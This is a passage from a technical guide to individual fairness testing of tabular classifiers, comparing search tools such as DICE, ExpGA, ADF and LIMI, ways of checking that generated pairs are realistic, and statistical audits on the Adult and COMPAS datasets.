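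DICE, the tool of Monjezi and colleagues, changes what the search tries to maximise. The other tools ask whether any change of protected attributes alters the decision. DICE counts how many distinct outcomes one person can get as those attributes vary. Two scores count as the same outcome if they are close enough, with a tolerance of 0.025 in the experiments. If a person can get k distinct outcomes, the amount of discrimination in bits is

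Q = log₂(k).

Suppose the protected attributes have 16 combinations, from two sexes, two races and four age bands. A person who gets the same outcome under all 16 has k = 1 and Q = 0. A person whose outcome depends only on age band, and differs for each band, has k = 4 and Q = 2. A person who gets a different outcome under every combination has k = 16 and Q = 4. The attribute-change test gives the last two people the same result, because both fail it.

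DICE's global phase tries all the combinations for a row and groups the resulting scores. It then takes two members of the largest group and changes the features on which their gradients agree, to try to split that group. When the number of groups or the distance between them increases, a standard optimiser searches nearby for more violations. The number of groups guides the search at every step, even when the decision stays the same.

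Sex, race and age have 90 combinations in the Adult dataset. Rows from the dataset initially produced about 14 distinct outcomes each, and within about 21 seconds DICE had found a row that produced about 36. In an hour, it generated roughly 230,000 test cases, but only about six reached the highest number of distinct outcomes. A developer can start with those six instead of reading thousands of failures in no particular order.

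The count is an incomplete measure of harm, though, because DICE considers the size of the gap between scores only to break ties. Suppose one person's score is either 0.10 or 0.90, depending on sex, and another's can be 0.50, 0.53, 0.56 or 0.59. DICE ranks the second person as the more serious case because they have four possible outcomes rather than two. A tester should therefore also sort the results by the largest difference in scores.

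### What the comparisons found

Fan and colleagues ran four tools for an hour each and repeated the test 30 times. The table shows the average results for sex in the Adult dataset, and the brackets give the share of tested rows that failed. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a support vector machine is a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest margin. Neither model provided the gradients that ADF needs.

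| Model | ExpGA | ADF | SG | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 141,049 (28.7%) | 24,974 (21.5%) | 871 (12.3%) | 1,797 (2.1%) |
| Random forest | 156,259 (56.9%) | Not applicable | 595 (5.5%) | 1,210 (2.1%) |
| Support vector machine | 145,226 (18.1%) | Not applicable | 0 (0%) | 386 (0.4%) |

ExpGA found the most violations in every case, even on the neural network, where ADF had the advantage of using the gradients. SG had a higher success rate than ExpGA in 3 of the 18 comparisons across the three datasets and three models. For age in the Bank Marketing dataset, which records whether a Portuguese bank's customers took up a deposit, 68.6 percent of the rows SG tested on the neural network failed, compared with 57.9 percent of ExpGA's. But SG tested only 3,776 rows in the hour, while ExpGA tested 46,802.

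Fan and colleagues calculated these success rates using only the rows that they checked for discrimination, not the queries that ExpGA needs to explain each seed. If a bank's system charges for queries or limits their number, ExpGA is less efficient than it appears from the table.

Speed also explains why ADF found more violations than SG in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. In 500 seconds on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, SG tested 1,482 different rows and found 280 violations, a success rate of 19 percent. ADF tested 22,977 rows, more than 15 times as many, and found 4,164 violations, a success rate of 18 percent.

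ADF's main advantage over Aequitas was in the global phase. Zhang and colleagues gave each tool 1,000 global attempts on Adult, then up to 1,000 local attempts around every violation found. With sex as the protected attribute, Aequitas found 37 violations in the global phase and ADF found 334, nine times as many. Aequitas went on to test 32,148 distinct rows and ADF 259,227, and the local attempts around ADF's extra violations account for nearly all of that difference. Of the rows tested, 18 percent failed for ADF, compared with 9 percent for Aequitas.

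Monjezi and colleagues gave each tool 15 minutes and averaged ten runs. For sex in Adult, Aequitas found about 10,400 violations, ADF 18,200, NeuronFair 21,600 and DICE 79,000. Over all the datasets, 78.2 percent of the rows in DICE's local phase failed, compared with 33.0 percent for ADF, 29.6 percent for NeuronFair and 20.6 percent for Aequitas. DICE took an average of 1.46 seconds to find its first violation, while Aequitas took 0.03. All the tools did worse on larger tables. On a health survey with 137 features, DICE found about 6,200 violations for sex and the other three found 1,000 or fewer.

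Counts from different papers can't be compared directly. The next table shows the results three groups of researchers got when they ran the same two tools on neural networks trained on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Test | Limit | Aequitas | ADF | ADF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 global attempts, then 1,000 per violation | 2,930 | 47,644 | 16 times |
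| Fan and colleagues | 1 hour | 1,797 | 24,974 | 14 times |
| Monjezi and colleagues | 15 minutes | 10,400 | 18,200 | 1.8 times |

Aequitas found almost six times as many violations in 15 minutes in one laboratory as in an hour in another. The researchers used different networks and computers, and Zhang and colleagues also removed duplicate rows before counting. The success rates have different denominators too, since Monjezi and colleagues report only the local phase while the others include both phases.

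ADF beat Aequitas in all three tests, so it is fairly certain that ADF ranks higher, but the size of its lead is uncertain. In each paper, the researchers' own tool came first. None of the three papers compared ExpGA with DICE, and dividing each tool's published counts by the time allowed would not show which is better.

The results for German Credit deserve less weight than those for Adult. German Credit's codes for sex are unreliable, and the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on it was 100 percent accurate, which suggests that the network had memorised the data.

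### Better seeds and newer searches

If the global phase matters so much, better starting rows, or seeds, should help every tool. Ma and colleagues note that SG, ADF and EIDIG cluster the data but still pick seeds at random within each cluster, so most seeds are not violations. Their method, I&D, trains a second model on a copy of the data with only the protected attributes changed. When the two models give a row different predictions, the prediction probably depends on the protected attributes, so I&D checks that row for a violation.

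I&D then groups the violations by which features explain the disagreement and takes seeds from each group in turn. Aequitas, SG, ADF and EIDIG found an average of 3,038 violations with these seeds and 1,803 with their usual ones. The method works with any type of model, but the tester needs the training data and must be able to train a similar model on it.

Other researchers have replaced individual parts of the older tools. Mamman and colleagues list one version of Aequitas that covers combinations of feature values systematically instead of sampling them at random, and another that changes features in sequence instead of choosing them by learned probabilities. They also describe a search by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward when it produces a discriminatory row and so learns which changes tend to produce one.

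*Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024) presents AFT, a black-box tool that approximates the model with decision trees, as SG does, but generates test cases by sampling paths through the trees. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) adds causal knowledge about the features to existing search tools. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) combines test runs with a constraint solver, which makes the search more complete but slower on complex networks.

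### Choosing a search

The choice depends first on what the tester can see, then on the type of model and the number of queries available.

| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Few enough possible rows to try them all | Try them all |
| Only a few thousand queries | Random sampling with an exact bound |
| Decisions but no scores | Aequitas, then SG if it finds little |
| Scores from any type of model | ExpGA |
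| Gradients of a neural network | DICE, or ADF for a simpler search |

With a budget of a few thousand queries, a directed search may end before it finds anything useful, while random sampling at least lets the tester estimate an upper bound on how common violations are. ADF and DICE need gradients, which a random forest doesn't provide, so ExpGA is the better choice for a forest even when the tester has full access to it. DICE suits a tester who wants to vary several protected attributes at once or rank violations by severity.

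A tester with enough budget can benefit from running two searches that rely on different assumptions, such as ExpGA and ADF, because one may find violations that the other misses. The tester also needs a separate random sample to report how common violations are.

### Signs that a search is failing

A search may find few or no violations even when a model has many. In the hour that Fan and colleagues allowed, SG found no violations for sex in a support vector machine trained on Adult, while ExpGA found 145,226. In a support vector machine trained on Bank Marketing, Aequitas found 41 violations for age and ExpGA found 29,574. A tester who ran only SG or Aequitas might have concluded that these models were fair or nearly fair.

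A tester can check a search by planting a violation. The tester wraps the model in a rule that reverses the decision for one sex in a small, known part of the table, such as renters aged 30 to 35 with two previous loans. If the search can't find this violation within its budget, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the model has none.

A large total can also be misleading if the violations come from only a few seeds. In ADF's local phase, a single seed can produce hundreds of violations that differ by an hour of work or a year of age. The tester should record which seed led to each violation and how many features separate the seeds. Fan and colleagues compared the variety of results by plotting 1,000 violations from each tool in two dimensions, and ExpGA's violations covered the largest area. Such a plot makes clusters easy to see, though reducing the data to two dimensions hides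 some differences.

Plotting distinct violations against the number of seeds or queries also helps. When Zhang and colleagues did this, ADF's line rose steadily, while Aequitas produced fewer and fewer new rows as it worked through its seeds. They suspect that Aequitas's single set of probabilities kept leading it back to rows it had already tried. A flat line means either that the tool has found most of the violations it can reach or that it is repeating itself. Restarting from different clusters helps to distinguish the two, because new violations would show that the tool had been repeating itself.

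Finally, the results should not depend much on the random numbers used. In the ten runs by Monjezi and colleagues, Aequitas averaged 8,800 violations for age in Adult, with a standard deviation of 7,200, so one run could easily have found several times as many as another. DICE averaged 112,000, with a standard deviation of only 2,000. A tester should run each search several times and report the spread. Runs with similar counts can still all miss the same region, so the tester should also compare the violations from each run to see whether they cover the same parts of the table.

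### Whether the tools still run

These tools can be hard to get working. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) set a limit of two hours to install and use each of the 41 open-source tools listed in the survey by Chen and colleagues, as a professional tester might. Two researchers worked through the list independently and succeeded with only five tools: LTDD, Fairea, scikit-fairness, FairRepair and RULER.

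Themis, Aequitas, ExpGA, ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE were on the list, but none passed. The reasons for exclusion included outdated programming languages, conflicts between software libraries, broken links and poor instructions, but the paper does not say which applied to each tool. Of the five that passed, only RULER generates discriminatory test inputs. The others find biased features, repair models or measure fairness in other ways. Only scikit-fairness still received regular updates.

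A tool that fails the strict two-hour limit may still work. Monjezi and colleagues ran Aequitas, ADF and NeuronFair from their public code, and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* reports experiments with six existing generators. Both teams were specialists with more time and a strong reason to persist. *Bita* (2025), which presents a conversational assistant for fairness testing, still describes broken dependencies and sparse documentation as common problems, though it cites earlier evaluations rather than new installation attempts.

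A tester who wants to use one of the original tools will probably have to recreate its old software environment. DICE, for example, ran on version 2.7.0 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Rewriting the search is often a reasonable alternative, since Aequitas and ExpGA both consist of a short loop around calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite SG because its code was not public. A tester who rewrites a search should first try it on a small model whose violations they have already found by testing every row.

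## Checking that the pairs found are possible people and separate faults

A search tool can report more violations than there are people in the dataset. In an hour, ExpGA found 156,259 violations for the attribute sex in a random forest trained on Adult, which has 48,842 rows. Some of these pairs may describe people who could not exist, and thousands may come from a single fault, so a tester has to check the pairs before reporting the total.

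Impossible people usually appear when a tool changes one column and leaves the others alone. For example, if a tool changes the sex to female in a husband's record from Adult but keeps the relationship column, the new record describes a female husband. The model saw almost no such records in training, so its output for this one is poor evidence of how it treats women. A tool can also generate an impossible record before it changes the protected attribute. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 10-year-old who gets a loan.

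Unrealistic rows can understate the problem as well as exaggerate it, so a tester can't treat a result from random rows as a worst case. In a neural network that Xiao and colleagues trained on the Adult dataset, changing race altered the decision for 7.1 percent of random rows but 16.3 percent of the dataset's own rows. For age, the shares were 10.7 and 26.9 percent.

### Searching among realistic rows

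Xiao and colleagues built a black-box tool, LIMI, that generates realistic rows from the start. It needs the model's scores and the training data, and it works as follows:

1. Train a generative adversarial network on the dataset. One half of this network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers (a latent vector) into a row. The other half tries to tell generated rows from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce more realistic rows.
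2. Draw a million latent vectors, turn them into rows, and have the model under test classify each row.
3. Keep the vectors whose rows the model classified with a score above 0.7, and fit a flat boundary that separates the two decisions in the space of latent vectors.
4. Move each latent vector straight to this boundary, and also try one point on either side of it.
5. Turn these points back into rows, change the protected attribute, and check whether the decision changes.

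If the boundary consists of the points where w·z + b = 0, and w is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, step 4 moves a latent vector z to

z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.

The two extra points, z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w, are needed because the flat boundary only approximates the model's real one. For sex in Adult, adding them raised the number of violations from 38,974 to 86,065. The method relies on earlier findings that a trained model's boundary runs close to most of the real data, so rows near it are both realistic and easy to flip.

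Xiao and colleagues measure realism by comparing a set of violations with the original dataset. One score measures how closely the distribution of each column matches, and another measures how closely the relationships between pairs of columns match. The naturalness score is the average of the two, with 100 percent meaning a perfect match. The table shows results for sex in the Adult dataset, with violations counted over at most an hour.

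| Tool | Violations | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 86,065 | 81.0% |
| ExpGA | 40,877 | 41.2% |
| NeuronFair | 12,791 | 63.9% |
| ADF | 11,540 | 63.8% |
| Aequitas | 3,484 | 50.5% |
| SG | 1,806 | 43.2% |

Across all the datasets, LIMI scored between 80 and 83 percent and the other tools between 41 and 74 percent. The gradient-based tools did better than the older black-box ones, perhaps because they start from real rows and change them in small steps.

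Naturalness describes a whole set of rows, so a score of 81 percent does not mean that 81 percent of the rows are possible. A set can match the dataset's averages and still contain some impossible people. Xiao and colleagues also score only the rows that LIMI finds, not the copies with the changed attribute. A copy can be impossible even when the original row is ordinary, for example when changing the sex of a husband produces a female husband.

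They defend changing the attribute alone on the grounds that protected attributes in Adult have an average correlation of only 0.09 with the other columns. But that average can be low even if one of the relationships is strong. Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, measured mutual information, which is zero when two columns are unrelated and increases as one predicts the other better. In Adult, sex and relationship had the second-highest value of any pair of columns.

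### Changing related features together

The simplest repair is to also change the columns that, by definition, must agree with the protected attribute. *Fairness Invariants* does this when it changes "husband" to "wife" along with sex. TabChange, Dahal and Kacker's method, also learns from the data what else should change.

TabChange first calculates the mutual information between the protected attribute and every other column. If no value exceeds 0.1, it changes the attribute alone. Otherwise, it trains an encoder, which compresses a row into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the row from the code and the protected attribute. It also trains a third network to predict the attribute from the code, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. If the attribute is sex, for example, and the code no longer reveals it, the decoder can rebuild the same row with the other sex, and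 the related columns should change to fit.

Dahal and Kacker judge the altered rows by whether they satisfy rules mined from the dataset and by how little they differ from the originals. When sex was changed in the Adult dataset, 99.8 percent of TabChange's rows satisfied the rules. An older method, a conditional variational autoencoder, reached 100 percent but changed the rows more: their average distance from the originals was 3.47, compared with 2.75 for TabChange. In 8 of 11 tests, TabChange produced the closest realistic row more often than any other method. It did badly in some of the others, including one on public health coverage data, where it produced the closest realistic row for only 1.5 percent of people, while the older method did so for 97.4 percent.

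The German Credit results show a weakness in the 0.1 threshold. Sex had a mutual information of at most 0.04 with any other column, so TabChange changed only sex, and 55 percent of the altered rows broke the mined rules. A column can be weakly related to each of the other columns and still depend on several of them in combination. The dataset's unreliable codes for sex may also contribute. Dahal and Kacker did not run a fairness test on the altered rows, so their results don't show how the method would affect the number of violations.

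Researchers disagree about whether a tester should change related features at all. Dahal and Kacker argue that ignoring these relationships can undermine the validity of a fairness test. *Fairness Invariants* describes a hiring program that supports their argument. The program's decision uses only college rank and years of experience, so it passes the attribute-change test. But belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank, and a higher number makes hiring less likely. Changing ethnicity and college rank together for 30,000 simulated applicants changed the decision for 2,250 of them.

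In that program, the researchers knew exactly how ethnicity affects college rank. A method that learns from data finds only that two columns vary together, and adjusting one to fit the other can hide discrimination. The earlier bank approves a loan if 0.8·income − 0.3·g − 1 is at least zero. It approves an applicant with an income of 1.40 if g = 0 and refuses the same applicant if g = 1. If applicants with g = 1 earn more on average because the bank's reputation deters lower earners in that group, a learned method might raise the income in the g = 1 copy to 1.90. The score is then 1.52 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.22, so the bank approves both records and the test finds no violation, even though the model still subtracts 0.3 for g = 1.

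The opposite error is also possible. If the bank drops g from its formula and people with g = 1 earn less, the altered copy has a lower income and the bank may refuse it. That is a violation only if a difference in income is not a legitimate reason to treat the two people differently, which the similarity metric should define, not a generative model.

Rules about which people are possible can themselves be unfair. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* places no such rules on the protected attribute, because a rule linking age to education, for example, would exclude a gifted student who graduated very young. Rules mined from common patterns may likewise reject anyone whose combination of features is rare.

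A tester can run both versions and report them separately. The first changes only the protected attribute and the columns that must agree with it by definition, which shows whether the model uses the attribute directly. The second also changes related features, which shows how group differences in those features affect the decision. The tester should list every feature changed in the second version so that readers can object to any of them.

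### How the definition of a violation affects the count

In the main result of *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, its method, CausalFT, improved existing search tools in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93 percent). CausalFT estimates which unprotected feature the protected attribute affects most, such as marital status when the protected attribute is age in the Adult dataset. During the search, the two members of a pair may differ in that feature as well as in the protected attribute.

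A pair that differs in both the protected attribute and an unprotected feature does not meet the usual definition, because the unprotected feature might explain the different decisions. CausalFT therefore repairs such pairs at the end. For each member, it searches the test data for a record that differs from it only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision. If it finds none, it discards the member. The final count uses the usual, stricter definition, so the looser one doesn't directly inflate the 93 percent.

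Only a third of the 1,296 comparisons behind the figure measure individual violations. The rest use two group measures calculated on generated rows, where a larger gap between groups does not necessarily mean a larger gap among real applicants. Any statistically significant gain also counts as a success, even a small one.

The size of the gain also depends on the unit of measurement. For sex in Adult, with a five-layer neural network, the number of pairs rose from about 2,600 to about 4,100 after repairs, but the share of generated records that failed, averaged over the six search tools, rose only from 27.5 to 28.5 percent. Two of the six tools did slightly worse with CausalFT.

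Some of the pair counts also seem to conflict with the counting rules. The counts should include only pairs with at least one member from the test data, which has 300 records for German Credit. If sex has two values, each record can be paired with only one copy that differs in sex, so there can be at most 300 pairs. But the paper reports an average of about 2,440 pairs even without CausalFT. Until someone explains the difference, the results are better evidence that CausalFT helps than of the size of its effect.

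### Summarising many pairs as a few patterns

A developer who receives thousands of pairs needs to know which to fix first and what they have in common. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a tool called HyFair. The paper's "clusters" are groups of scores, not people. Like DICE, HyFair counts the distinct outcomes one person can get, but it does so by dividing scores into 20 bands, each 0.05 wide. In one network trained on Adult, HyFair found an average of 2,245 violations, fewer than four of which reached the maximum of 19 bands.

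HyFair then looks for the conditions that make the model so erratic:

1. Create 5,000 rows near the worst violations and count the bands for each.
2. Label the top 5 percent as "high" and the rest as "low".
3. Fit a decision tree that separates the two, and read off the conditions on each path that leads to "high".
4. Generate rows that break those conditions. Keep the rule only if the average number of bands falls by enough.

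For the same network, one rule describes people who are not married to a civilian spouse, work at most 64 hours a week, have capital gains of at most $11,000, and have certain types of employer and countries of origin. Rows that met the extracted rules had scores in 11.7 bands on average, compared with 2.5 for rows that did not. The check in step 4 is useful because a decision tree will produce rules even when they describe only chance patterns.

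*Fairness Invariants* presents a related tool, Remi, which learns from pairs that pass as well as pairs that fail. It labels each pair "fair" or "unfair" and fits a decision tree to the labels, and each path to an "unfair" leaf becomes a rule. The measures of a rule's quality are its confidence, which is the share of matching pairs that are violations, and its coverage, which is the share of all violations that match the rule.

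In the hiring program, Remi's 97 rules covered 98 percent of the 2,250 violations. One rule covered 301 of them. It describes applicants with a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25 and about 12 to 15 years of experience, whose rank rises to between 17.85 and 22.95 when their ethnicity changes.

Even 97 rules overstate the number of faults. The program hires people whose college rank is less than 5 above their years of experience, and also anyone with a rank of 5 or below. Adding 5 to the rank therefore changes the decision for nearly everyone whose original rank is between 0 and 5 above their experience. This one condition covers almost all the violations. It forms a diagonal strip, which the tree has to cover with many small boxes because it can split on only one feature at a time. A tester who sees a series of neighbouring rules should check whether one condition on a sum, difference or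 ratio of two features would replace them.

### Retraining on the pairs

Developers often use the violations as extra training data. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, for instance, gives the generated member of each pair the same label as the real one, adds the corrected pairs to the training data, and retrains the model. This can work, but the evidence for it depends on how the retrained model is tested.

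Xiao and colleagues' check is the most useful because it tests the retrained networks on random rows that were not used in the search. For retraining, they added violations equal in number to 30 percent of the rows in the original dataset. The table shows the share of rows that failed before and after retraining with LIMI's violations.

| Dataset and attribute | Random rows | Dataset's own rows | Accuracy |
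|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.1% to 2.5% | 16.3% to 8.6% | 88.2% to 87.0% |
| Adult, age | 10.7% to 5.9% | 26.9% to 17.3% | 88.2% to 86.9% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 25.8% to 13.2% | 27.9% to 17.0% | 93.7% to 92.5% |
| Health survey, sex | 7.8% to 3.3% | 11.7% to 9.7% | 95.1% to 94.8% |

Retraining roughly halved the failure rate on random rows and lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but a sixth of the people in Bank Marketing still got a different decision when their age changed.

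The less realistic violations from ExpGA helped less. With the same number of rows, the failure rate for race in Adult, measured on random rows, fell only from 7.1 to 6.9 percent. In Bank Marketing, ExpGA's rows also widened the gap in positive predictions between age groups from 23 to 28 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to realism, which is plausible, but LIMI's rows were also chosen differently.

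*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* reports larger gains but also a larger loss of accuracy. In its six-layer networks, the share of generated records that failed dropped by up to 29 percentage points, while accuracy dropped by up to 5.8 points. But the researchers tested the retrained models with CausalFT again, and a model may learn to handle the kind of record that one tool generates while remaining unfair on others.

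Akash and colleagues also searched their retrained networks again with HyFair, and the results were much less consistent. Retraining alone lowered the share of generated rows that failed in 12 of 18 networks and raised it in the other six. In one network trained on Adult, the share rose from 57.0 to 81.3 percent. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points, so checking accuracy would not reveal that retraining had made a model less fair. The researchers suspect that retraining creates new faults, which would require another search.

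An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and use the extracted rules as guardrails. When an applicant matches a rule, the system withholds its decision and refers the case to a person. In the hiring program, this cut violations from 2,250 to 2, and *Fairness Invariants* reports reductions of 40 to 70 percent in neural networks. Guardrails are not always reliable either. In one of HyFair's Adult networks, the share of generated rows that failed rose from 53.3 to 68.6 percent after the researchers added the rules.

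A guardrail removes violations by referring cases to a human reviewer instead of letting the model decide them, so a broad enough rule would remove them all. Anyone who uses one should report how many real applicants it refers, how many of those the model would have treated fairly, and whether one group has to wait for a human decision more often than another.

### A triage procedure

A tester can reduce a long list of pairs to a short list of faults in five steps. At each step, the tester should set pairs aside with a stated reason instead of deleting them, so that others can check the exclusions.

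1. **Validity.** Check both members of each pair, since the changed copy is often the impossible one. Use firm rules for contradictions, such as a female husband or a person with more years of work than of life. Where possible, repair the copy and query the model again. Merely unusual people stay on the list.

2. **Duplicates.** Merge pairs that differ by a small step, such as an hour of work. Then fit a decision tree to the failing and passing pairs, check its rules on fresh rows, and combine neighbouring rules that describe one pattern. If correcting the model for one rule also removes the violations under another, the two probably had the same cause.

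3. **Closeness to real records.** Measure the distance from each found record to the nearest real one, and compare it with the distances between real records and their own nearest neighbours. A found record that is more isolated than 99 percent of real people deserves a lower priority. It may still describe someone who will apply next year, or a member of a group that the dataset barely covers. Count how many real records match each rule too, because a fault that affects 2,000 current applicants is more urgent than one that affects none.

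4. **Size of the score gap.** Within each group of pairs, record the typical gap and the largest, since nearly equal scores can also produce opposite decisions. A large gap matters even if both scores fall on the same side of the cut-off, since the cut-off may move.

5. **Expert review.** Show people who know the task a few pairs from each group, along with a sample of the pairs set aside in step 1. Hide the model's decisions at first. Ask whether both people could exist and whether anything in their records would justify treating them differently. If reviewers accept many of the pairs that the validity rules rejected, the rules are too strict and the tester should repeat the earlier steps.

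The resulting report has one entry for each fault. Each entry gives the rule in plain words, the rule's confidence and coverage, the number of real records it matches, the largest score gap and one example pair. The raw count of violations is included as a supporting detail.

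## Statistical tests of a whole model against a similarity metric

A developer can start repairs from a list of faults, but a regulator may want a single answer about whether the whole model treats similar people differently by more than a stated tolerance, or whether the apparent unfairness could be due to chance in which records the tester drew. Two statistical tests address this question, and each shares some authors with the sensitive-subspace metric.

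Both tests start from a sample of real records with known outcomes, called the audit records. The tester measures the model's loss, or prediction error, on each record. The tester then changes the records' features in ways that the similarity metric counts as small, and looks for the changes that increase the loss most. If the model treats similar people alike, these changes can't increase the loss by much.

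### Moving records within a transport budget

Xue and colleagues limit the moves with a transport budget, ε. The squared distance between a record's old and new positions, averaged over all records, may not exceed ε. Moves between people at distance zero use none of the budget. The tester can move a few records a long way or many records a little, but may not change any record's outcome.

Suppose everyone in an audit sample repaid their loan, and the loss is 1 minus the chance of approval. Sixty percent of the sample live in postcodes where applicants have a 0.8 chance of approval, so their loss is 0.2. The other 40 percent have a 0.5 chance, so their loss is 0.5. The metric puts the two groups 0.2 apart, so moving a record from one to the other has a squared distance of 0.2² = 0.04. If the tester's budget limits the average squared distance over the sample to 0.01, the tester can move a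 quarter of all the records from the first group to the second. The loss on each moved record rises by 0.3, so the average loss rises by 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. This rise is the test statistic, which Xue and colleagues call FaiTH, for Fair Transport Hypothesis.

These applicants violate the Lipschitz condition because their chances differ by 0.3 and they are only 0.2 apart. A test result of 0.075 would not reveal the violation, because the test measures average damage and a model that meets the condition could have a statistic as high as √ε = 0.10 under the same loss and budget.

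With more than two kinds of record, a linear program finds the best moves. Let f(i) be the share of audit records of kind i, ℓ(i) the model's loss on that kind, and c(i, j) the cost of moving from kind i to kind j. The unknowns Π(i, j) are the shares to move. The program is to

maximise Σ Π(i, j) [ℓ(j) − ℓ(i)],

subject to Σ Π(i, j) c(i, j) ≤ ε, with the shares that start from each kind i adding up to f(i).

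The tester needs only black-box access to get the losses, but the program must include every possible kind of record. The method therefore works only for finite feature spaces, so a tester must divide columns such as income into bands. With K kinds of record, there are K² unknowns. If sex, race and type of charge have two values each, and age and previous offences have three bands each, there are 72 combinations. Including the outcome doubles this to 144, which gives 20,736 unknowns. A computer can solve a program of that size quickly, but a table with 9.2 million possible rows would need about 85 trillion unknowns.

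### Why the ordinary bootstrap can fail

The tester also needs a margin of error, because another sample would give a different statistic. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples of n records from the n audit records, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic on each. The spread of those values gives the margin of error.

The bootstrap works when a statistic changes smoothly with the data. The optimal value of a linear program can have kinks, where a slight shift in the data changes which set of moves is best. The larger of two averages is a simpler example. When the true averages are equal, the larger sample average rises if either one rises but falls only if both fall. The bootstrap then gets the statistic's spread wrong, and a larger sample doesn't fix the error.

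Xue and colleagues cite Fang and Santos's theorem that, under these conditions, the ordinary bootstrap is reliable only if the statistic has no kink at the true values. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) adds that kinks can cancel out when an audit compares two related estimates, so a kink in one part does not prove that the bootstrap fails.

One replacement for the ordinary bootstrap is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws much smaller samples. The rule of thumb is m = 2√n, or about 89 records out of 2,000. Another is the numerical bootstrap, which adds random noise to the observed shares and solves the program again. Xue and colleagues expect most problems to have no kink at the true values. They suggest plotting the ordinary bootstrap's results and distrusting it if they don't form a bell curve.

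The tester then rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair to within a tolerance δ if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is above δ.

### Results on COMPAS

Xue and colleagues trained models on 70 percent of the COMPAS data, audited them on the other 30 percent, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They used the zero-or-infinity metric behind the attribute-change test, with race and sex as the protected attributes. The loss was 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

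With this metric, every permitted move has distance zero, so the budget has no effect. The statistic is the share of records that the model gets right as they stand but wrong after some change of race or sex. A tester could count these records directly and use an exact binomial interval, without a linear program or a special bootstrap.

The table gives averages over the 50 splits. The group gap is the difference in statistical parity, in percentage points.

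| Model | Statistic | Lower bound | Accuracy | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 | 67% | 26 |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 0.14 | 66% | 6 |
| Learned fair representation | 0.07 | 0.06 | 66% | 13 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 | 65% | 8 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.01 | 66% | 22 |

The tolerance was 0.0365, so on average only the regularised regression passed. This model has a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. Xue and colleagues discarded the penalty sizes that failed the test on separate validation data, then chose the most accurate of the rest. In their detailed example, the chosen model dropped sex but kept race. It could still pass because the tolerance allows race to change some predictions.

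The solution to the linear program also shows where a model is unfair. In one audit, the plain regression correctly predicted that 50 men over 45 would reoffend, 31 of them Black and 19 White. It would have predicted that they would not reoffend if they had been women, in nearly every case White women. It was fair to people aged 25 to 45 and to those with one to three previous offences.

The tolerance has a weak basis. Xue and colleagues set it at the midpoint of estimates, taken from Wikipedia, of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. They argue that a model's performance should deteriorate by no more than the justice system's error rate. But a wrongful conviction is a different kind of error from a prediction that depends on race, so a court that tolerates some wrongful convictions need not tolerate such predictions.

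The choice of tolerance matters for the plain regression. Its lower bound averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so if the bounds are normally distributed, the regression would have passed in roughly a quarter of the splits.

The experiments audit models that the researchers trained on COMPAS data, so they don't show how the commercial COMPAS instrument treats defendants. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the results as revealing bias in that instrument.

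### Following the gradient of the loss

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, extend the approach to continuous features. They replace the linear program with a gradient-flow attack, which moves each record separately. It needs the model's gradients, so it suits a company's own auditors better than outsiders. For an audit record x₀ with outcome y, the attack moves a copy x in the direction

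∇[ℓ(f(x), y) − λ d(x, x₀)²].

The first term pulls the copy towards a higher loss, and the second pulls it back towards people similar to the original. The constant λ sets the price of distance. Directions that the metric ignores cost nothing. The test has five steps:

1. Place a copy of the record at its original position.
2. Calculate the direction above and move the copy a small step that way.
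3. Repeat a fixed number of times. Maity and colleagues used 500 steps on Adult.
4. Divide the model's loss on the moved copy by its loss on the original. A ratio of 1 means that the move made no difference.
5. Average the ratios over all n audit records and calculate a lower bound.

If S is the average ratio and V its standard deviation, the lower bound at 95 percent confidence is

T = S − 1.645 V/√n.

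The model fails if T is above the tolerance. Nobody can guarantee finding the worst move for a neural network, so Maity and colleagues define the statistic by a fixed procedure that other testers can repeat. Each record gives one ratio, and the average of many independent ratios is approximately normal, so the test needs no bootstrap. The theory requires audit records that the developer did not use for training.

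Maity and colleagues adapt the tolerance of 1.25 from the four-fifths rule, reasoning that a person's loss should rise to at most 5/4 of its original value.

Suppose the average ratio is 1.40 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With 500 records, the lower bound is 1.40 − 1.645 × 1.5/√500 = 1.29 and the model fails, but with only 200 records the bound falls to 1.23 and the same model passes. The tester needs at least 271 records to reject the model.

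A second version of the test uses error rates instead of losses. It divides the error rate on the moved records by the error rate on the originals and compares the ratio with the same tolerance.

### Results on Adult

Maity and colleagues tested four networks on the Adult dataset. They randomly split its 45,222 people ten times, using 80 percent for training and 20 percent for auditing. None of the networks took race or sex as an input, so an attribute-change test would have found no violations. The similarity metric was based on a sensitive subspace built from two logistic regressions, one predicting sex and the other race.

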